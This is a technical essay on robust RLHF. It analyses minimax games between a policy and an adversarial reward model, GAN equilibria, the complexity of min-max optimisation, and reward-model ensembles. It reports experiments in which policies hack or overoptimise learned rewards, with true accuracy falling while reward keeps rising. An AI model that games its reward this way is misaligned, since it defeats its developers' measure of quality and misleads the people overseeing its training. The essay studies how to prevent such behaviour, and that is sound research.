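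With a larger η, the adversary can cross w₂ = 0, and the cycle returns. But in the guarantee by Liu and colleagues, η, the weight on the value, shrinks like 1/√N, so with enough comparisons the adversary can no longer cross. A hard likelihood threshold also prevents crossing. With ten thousand comparisons of e₂ with o, a path through w₂ = 0 would lower the log-likelihood by about 1,100 nats, far more than a slack of 2 allows.

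Xu and colleagues suggest that starting PET from the fitted reward model makes fine-tuning easier because the loss is already low. That seems right, but in this game the starting point also determines which policy training produces. It is unknown how high such loss barriers are for real reward models, and large networks may have low-loss paths around them.

### Convergence without an equilibrium

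The best-studied games between networks are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network tries to fool a discriminator network. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that several standard versions of this game have no saddle point when the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly.

In their one-dimensional case, the data have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation above 1, while the generator can produce any mean but no standard deviation above 1. The discriminator is a function D whose slope never exceeds 1, and it is trained to make the average of D on the data exceed the average on the generator's output. The generator's best choice when it moves first is mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best discriminator against it is D(x) = |x|, because the real data lie farther from zero on average. But if that discriminator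 stays fixed, the generator can keep improving its score by moving its mean farther from zero, so no pair of moves is stable.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained networks. They ran three standard GAN methods on a dataset of handwritten digits and one of celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. The generator could not have improved its score at a saddle point. In all six runs its score improved rapidly, while the images became much worse. This is strong evidence that GAN training can look successful and still stop at a point that is not even a local saddle point.

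The test suggested earlier for PET can miss the problem if the adversary continues from where it stopped. In the five-response game, the local solution passes this test because the adversary cannot cross the barrier. To detect the problem, a developer has to restart the adversary from fresh weights and refit it to the comparisons. About half of the restarts would reach the other sign and show that the policy's worst-case value is near 0.

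Jin and colleagues explain how training can be stable without even a local saddle point. They call a point local minimax if the player who moves first cannot gain from a small move once the other player has made its best nearby reply. When the second player learns much faster than the first, the stable limits of gradient descent-ascent are exactly these points, apart from degenerate cases. In their example, the payoff is −x² + 5xy − y², and the first player chooses x to minimize it while the second chooses y to maximize it. At (0, 0), the first player could lower the payoff by changing x if y stayed fixed. But the second player would reply with y = 5x/2, which raises the payoff to 5.25x², so the first player does better by staying at 0. The first player's guarantee covers only nearby replies, and the mirror reward is not near the true one.

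Gradient training can do better when both players can randomize their strategies. Gidel and colleagues trained two small networks on a three-battlefield version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides its soldiers among battlefields. Each network turned random noise into an allocation, so it played a mixed strategy. The amount each player could lose to a separately computed best response, averaged over 40 runs, fell toward zero during training. A reward model lacks this randomness because it gives each response one score.

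### How hard the search is in the worst case

Even an approximate stationary point can take too long to find. At such a point, neither player can improve its payoff to first order by more than a small tolerance ε. For ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds one within a constant times 1/ε² evaluations of the function and its gradient. Games can require far more evaluations, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. If the payoff is neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser, and each player has d variables between 0 and 1, every algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in some power of d in the worst case. This holds for tolerances that shrink polynomially with d, even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between evaluations or also uses a fixed number of higher derivatives.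 Whether a constant tolerance is easier remains open.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved hardness for games in which one player's move restricts the other's. A policy and a reward model do not restrict each other this way. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even without such restrictions, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. They link this hardness to cycling. Descent-ascent in general has no quantity that falls with each small step, as the function's value does in gradient descent on a single function. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that even when each player controls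 a single number, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case.

These theorems concern payoffs built to be difficult, so they do not predict that a given RLHF run will fail. They also apply only when both sides are non-convex, as when the policy is a language model and training adjusts its weights. If the policy could set its probabilities directly, the payoff would be concave on its side, and Bernasconi and colleagues note that finding local solutions would then take only polynomially many evaluations. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, methods for this case search for a stationary point of the maximum over the concave player's moves. In the reward game that maximum is V*(r) plus the weighted data loss, so these methods solve the reward-first problem locally. The policy-first problem instead requires the global minimum over reward networks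 for each policy, which no efficient method can find in general.

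## Can ensembles or larger networks make the two values equal?

Ensembles and larger networks can make the two values equal, but some ways of closing the gap also lower the policy-first value. The gap exists because an adversary that moves first must commit to a single network and cannot use an average of several. A developer can close it by allowing averages, widening the network until it can compute them, or adding a reward that lies below all the others. Allowing averages leaves the pessimistic policy unchanged, but the other two changes can make it more cautious.

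### Letting the adversary average reward models

Suppose the adversary may play any weighted average Σ tᵢ rᵢ of reward models from R. The log-likelihood is concave, so the average still meets the threshold, even if no single network of that size can compute it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses the same property of the Bradley-Terry loss to swap the max and min in its method, but still has to assume that the reward class is compact and the payoff is convex-like.

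By the convex hull formula, allowing averages leaves the policy-first value where it was and lowers the reward-first value to meet it. For a given list of rewards, the adversary's best weights solve

minimise V*(Σ tᵢ rᵢ) over weights tᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to one.

This problem is convex, because V* is convex and the average is linear in the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. The slope in tᵢ is the expected reward, relative to the baseline, that the current best-response policy earns under rᵢ. Descent therefore shifts weight toward the rewards under which that policy does badly. At the minimum, every reward with positive weight gives the policy the same value, and no other reward on the list gives it less. With a KL penalty, the best response to the average reward at the minimum is the policy-first policy for the list.

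In the five-response game, the best weights are one half on each of the two rewards. Their average is 0 for o and 1 for every other response. The best policy for this average is the policy-first policy from before, which earns a true reward of 0.916 at β = 1.

The problem is also convex in the penalised game, provided that the adversary pays the average loss of a random draw, Σ tᵢ L(rᵢ).

### How many reward models the average needs

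A version space usually contains infinitely many rewards, so the developer has to find out which ones to average. One procedure builds the list as it goes:

1. Train the policy to be the best response to the current average reward, starting from any member of R.
2. Search R for the network that gives this policy its lowest value.
3. Add that network to the average with weight 2/(t + 2), where t counts the rounds from 0, and scale down the older weights to make room.

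This is the Frank–Wolfe method applied to V*. If all scores lie in a range of width B, then after T rounds V* at the average is within 2B²/(β(T + 2)) of the policy-first value. With β = 0.1B, reducing the error to 0.01B takes about 2,000 rounds. The developer can also bound the remaining error, because the policy-first value always lies between V* at the current average and the lowest value found in step 2.

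The exponential-weights method needs the policies from every round at deployment. Here the developer deploys one policy and needs the reward models only during training. But each round still requires a global search for the worst network, and averaging does not make that search easier.

A much shorter list would be enough if the developer knew which networks to put on it. Let r̄ be the optimal average. Treat its weights as probabilities, draw k rewards from R with those probabilities, and let r̂ be their plain average. For one prompt, the formula for V* gives

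V*(r̂) − V*(r̄) = β log E[e^((r̂ − r̄)/β)] − (average of r̂ − r̄ under the baseline),

where E averages over responses from the best response to r̄.

1. Averaged over the random draws, the baseline term is zero, because r̂ equals r̄ on average.
2. The logarithm is concave, so moving the average over draws inside it can only raise the result.
3. For each response, r̂ − r̄ is a mean of k independent errors, each with a range of at most B. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the average of e^((r̂ − r̄)/β) by e^(B²/(8kβ²)).

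The excess is therefore at most B²/(8kβ) on average, so some choice of k networks does at least that well. With β = 0.1B, 125 networks are enough to keep the excess to at most 0.01B. The bound also holds when averaged over many prompts, and it does not depend on the size of the networks or the number of possible responses. Setting k = 1 shows that the duality gap of any version space is at most B²/(8β). In the five-response game at β = 1, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.222.

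Approximating the policy takes more networks than approximating the value. Combining this bound with Pinsker's inequality, as before, shows that the best response to r̂ loses at most B²/(4β√k) in true reward compared with the policy-first policy. This guarantees a loss of at most 0.1B with 625 networks when β = 0.1B, and with 62,500 when β = 0.01B.

### One wide network in place of many

A developer may prefer a single large reward model to hundreds of small ones. Gidel and colleagues note that a weighted average of k networks with the same number of layers is itself a network about k times as wide. This wider network contains the k networks side by side, with no connections between them. It multiplies each output layer by its weight tᵢ and adds the outputs. In the five-response game, the average of the two rewards is (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2, which takes four hidden neurons, while each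 reward alone takes two.

They call the space of networks "almost" convex for this reason. This is consistent with Petersen and Zech's result that the set of networks with one fixed architecture has holes of every size. An average of small networks belongs to the class of larger networks, but averages of those larger networks may again lie outside that class.

Gidel and colleagues use this construction to prove a minimax theorem for players of limited capacity. They assume that the payoff depends on the two networks only through the functions or distributions they compute, and that it is linear in each. They also assume that the weights are bounded and that the payoff changes at a bounded rate as the weights change. The proof has three steps.

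1. Let each player choose from the convex hull of its class of small networks. By Sion's theorem, this game has a saddle point.
2. Draw networks at random from each player's mixture at the saddle point. By Hoeffding's inequality and a covering argument, a finite sample does nearly as well against every opposing network.
3. Combine each sample into one large network.

For the second step, the number of networks that a player needs in order to come within ε of the value is at most

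(4D²d/ε²) log(4WS√d/ε),

where d is the number of weights in the opponent's network, D is the most that the player can change the payoff by switching networks, W bounds the weights and S is the payoff's Lipschitz constant. If the policy has a billion weights and ε is a tenth of D, the factor before the logarithm is already 4 × 10¹¹. This is a worst-case bound, and two networks are enough in the five-response game.

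Gidel and colleagues expect small numbers in practice. Their example is a generative adversarial network whose discriminator can guarantee a payoff of zero by being constant. This is the discriminator's best possible result if the generator can reproduce the data. The zero reward would play a similar role for the adversary here, but informative preference data exclude it from R.

The third step works differently for a player that chooses a distribution. Gidel and colleagues represent the distribution with a ReLU network that turns a random number between 0 and 1 into an output. A larger network can split that interval into k parts and run a different small network on each part, which reproduces the mixture of those networks except for a small error at the boundaries. Language models do not generate text this way, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. It also does not cover the KL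 penalty, which is not linear in the policy.

The resulting guarantee covers only opponents much smaller than the networks themselves. Two networks with p weights each form an approximate saddle point against opponents with roughly ε√p weights, up to constants and a logarithm. If each network has ten billion weights and ε = 0.1, those opponents have about ten thousand weights. A policy with this guarantee is safe against reward models that small, but it may still have a very low value under a reward model of its own size.

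Gidel and colleagues did not test this trade-off in their experiment, because they did not vary the network size. The networks that learned Colonel Blotto had four hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Their input was 16-dimensional noise, while the theorem requires a single random number. The trained networks learned to avoid splitting soldiers evenly or concentrating them on one battlefield, both of which are easy to exploit.

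### Width against pessimism

A wider class contains the averages of the smaller networks, but it also contains other functions that fit the data, and these can lower the policy-first value. Suppose the data are unlimited, no score may fall below 0, and the reward in the five-response game is a sum of units c|w·x|. Each unit takes two ReLU neurons, and its output weight c can be positive or negative.

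With two units, the class contains the average of the true reward and its mirror. Every reward that fits the data then gives p and m a total score of at least 2, so the policy-first value at β = 1 stays at 0.865 and the gap closes at no cost. With four units, the class also contains

|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁| − |x₂|,

which scores e₁ and e₂ at 1 and the other three responses at 0. It predicts the comparisons exactly as well as the true reward does. The gap is again zero, but both values are now 0.523. The smaller network could lower p only by raising m, which gave the policy a reason to use both. The larger one can lower both at once.

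With unlimited width, a network can fit any scores on finitely many responses, so the class behaves like a table with a separate entry for each response. The adversary can then give the lowest permitted score to every response that nobody has compared.

Limiting the size of the output weights avoids this. The networks can have any number of units, but |w₁| and |w₂| must be at most 1 and the absolute values of the output weights must sum to at most M. This class is convex, because averaging two networks places their units side by side and halves their output weights. If M = 1, the only rewards that fit the comparisons are the true reward, its mirror and their averages, so the policy-first value stays at 0.865. The reward that lowers both p and m needs output weights whose absolute values sum to 4. A developer has to choose M large enough to include the true reward and small enough to exclude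 such functions. The argument applies to networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks would need a different limit.

Width can also raise the policy-first value, because the likelihood threshold is set relative to the best fit in the class. In the length example, the best one-neuron network has a log-likelihood of −1.01, while a two-neuron network can compute |x| and reach −0.63. With the slack still at 0.2, the threshold rises from −1.21 to −0.83, which excludes every one-neuron network. An even split between short and long responses then guarantees 0.67 instead of 0.20. However, the theory requires more slack as the class grows, which would undo part of this gain.

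### Taking the lowest score for each response

Ensemble methods often give each response the lowest score that any member gives it. The function r_min(y) = minᵢ rᵢ(y) lies below every reward in the ensemble. Once the developer adds it to the set, it is the worst reward against every policy, so the order of moves makes no difference. (This assumes that all the rewards agree about the baseline.)

In the five-response game, r_min scores both p and m at 0. Independent intervals have the same effect, because the scores of p and m each range from 0 to 2. The table compares the options at β = 1.

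| Adversary's choices | Reward-first value | Policy-first value | True reward of the reward-first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network from R | 1.087 | 0.865 | 0.502 or 1.363 |
| Weighted averages of networks in R | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.916 |
| Lowest score for each response, or independent intervals | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.881 |

The guaranteed value falls by 0.342, but the true reward falls by only 0.035 and remains above the reference policy's 0.800. Extra pessimism lowers the true reward only slightly here because e₁ and e₂ are good responses that the data cover. The loss would be larger if the good responses were ones whose scores the networks tie together.

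Taking the minimum can also discard information in the data. In the length example, the minimum of the two rewards at the threshold scores all three lengths equally. That function fits the comparisons no better than chance and misses the threshold, and the best policy under it is the reference policy. Yet under both rewards, an even split between short and long responses scores 0.20 higher than medium ones.

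Two reward models may score responses to the same prompt at different overall levels, and the minimum is then simply the score from the lower model. *Helping or Herding?* addresses this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Averages do not need this correction because subtracting the baseline already removes such shifts in level.

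The intervals of Ahmed and colleagues do not depend on which networks are in an ensemble, but the squared radius of their confidence ellipsoid grows with the number of possible responses. If each of A responses appears in n comparisons, the width of each response's interval is roughly a constant times √(A/n). When the responses are whole texts, A is so large that the intervals would cover the entire range of scores.

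### Experiments with reward ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data. They differed only in their random seed, which set the output layer's initial weights and the order of the data. The ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. The study compared the ensemble's mean, its minimum for each response, and its mean minus a multiple of its variance.

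Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the scores of 44-million-parameter reward models: the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, all three improved the final score by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels, the improvement rose to about 75%. The mean still led to reward hacking with these labels, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance. Ensembles of four and five members usually performed about the same.

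The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* also differed in pretraining, as they came from five separately pretrained language models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. On a summarisation task, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

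Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. With best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the initial policy 90% of the time for these ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretraining run, and 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards was worse overall than taking the mean, though slightly better with small models on summarisation.

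All the ensembles still had faults that their members shared. When researchers trained an assistant against the mean of five models from different pretraining runs, the proportion of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length on the summarisation task. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

A full ensemble may not be necessary for these benefits. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained three linear output layers on one shared network and found that they performed about as well under PPO as three separate reward models. Any average of the three output layers is another output layer of the same network, so the adversary can average them without making the network larger. But these rewards all depend on the same features, so they exclude any reward that needs different features.

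*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models from different families as evaluators, including the model being trained. It rewarded each solution with the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes" to approve it. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first but fell with longer training while the reward kept rising.

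Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this can happen. Write each judge's score as the true quality plus an error. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

More judges reduce the first term but not the shared part, which approaches ρσ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges reduced the error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share.

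They also compared rules for combining five judges. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and they used each rule to pick one solution per problem. The pick was correct 10.8% of the time with the minimum, 10.0% with the mean and 7.5% with the best single judge. No rule was reliably better than the mean, but the model solved so few problems that the test could have missed a moderate difference. Together, the experiments provide solid evidence that ensembles help, but little evidence about whether the minimum is better than the mean.

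### Do a few training seeds represent the version space?

Ensembles or larger networks probably don't make the two values equal. A policy that does well under every reward in an ensemble from R also does well under their averages, but its value under other rewards in R can be much lower. Its worst score over the ensemble is therefore not a lower bound on its true value.

In the five-response game, a random seed is equally likely to produce the true reward or its mirror, so five seeds all agree one time in 16. Even when they disagree, the unweighted mean can be a poor choice. If one seed produces the true reward and four produce the mirror, then at β = 1 the best response to the mean earns a true reward of 0.654, less than the reference policy. Optimising the weights restores the policy that earns 0.916. None of the experiments above optimised the weights.

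With more features, seeds cover much less of R. Suppose five networks are trained in the game with 100 features, where the data leave every sign free. A policy that gives each feature the sign most of the networks give it scores about 37 out of 100 under each network on average. But the networks' signs are unrelated to the true ones, so the policy's expected true reward is about 8, the same as for a random combination of signs. All five networks would overrate this policy by similar amounts.

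In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as the number n of averaged reward models grows, the true reward of the KL-penalised policy approaches the best achievable reward at a rate of 1/√n. They assume that independent training runs are correct on average for every response, and leave systematic bias to future work. The five-response game violates this assumption. As more seeds are averaged there, the scores of p and m both approach 1, although their true scores are 2 and 0. The policy therefore approaches the pessimistic policy, which earns 0.916, while the best policy earns 1.363.

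Disagreement within the ensemble does not reveal errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that if we add any function to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, so we cannot tell real quality from a shared error using the scores alone.

Preference data can sometimes reveal an error that every member of an ensemble shares. In the assistant data for *Helping or Herding?*, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. A reward model that gives lists no extra credit should therefore fit the data about as well as one that does, so R would contain a model without this bias. An adversary searching all of R could use that model against a policy that writes too many lists, but an adversary limited to the ensemble could not, because all five members scored lists too highly.

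Ordinary training also does not search for such a model, because it only optimizes each seed to fit the comparisons. PET and the second step of the averaging procedure do search for rewards that give the current policy a low value, but a gradient search that starts from an existing member can get stuck behind the same loss barriers as before. Starting from several pretraining runs would help, but it would still not guarantee that the list includes the worst reward in R.
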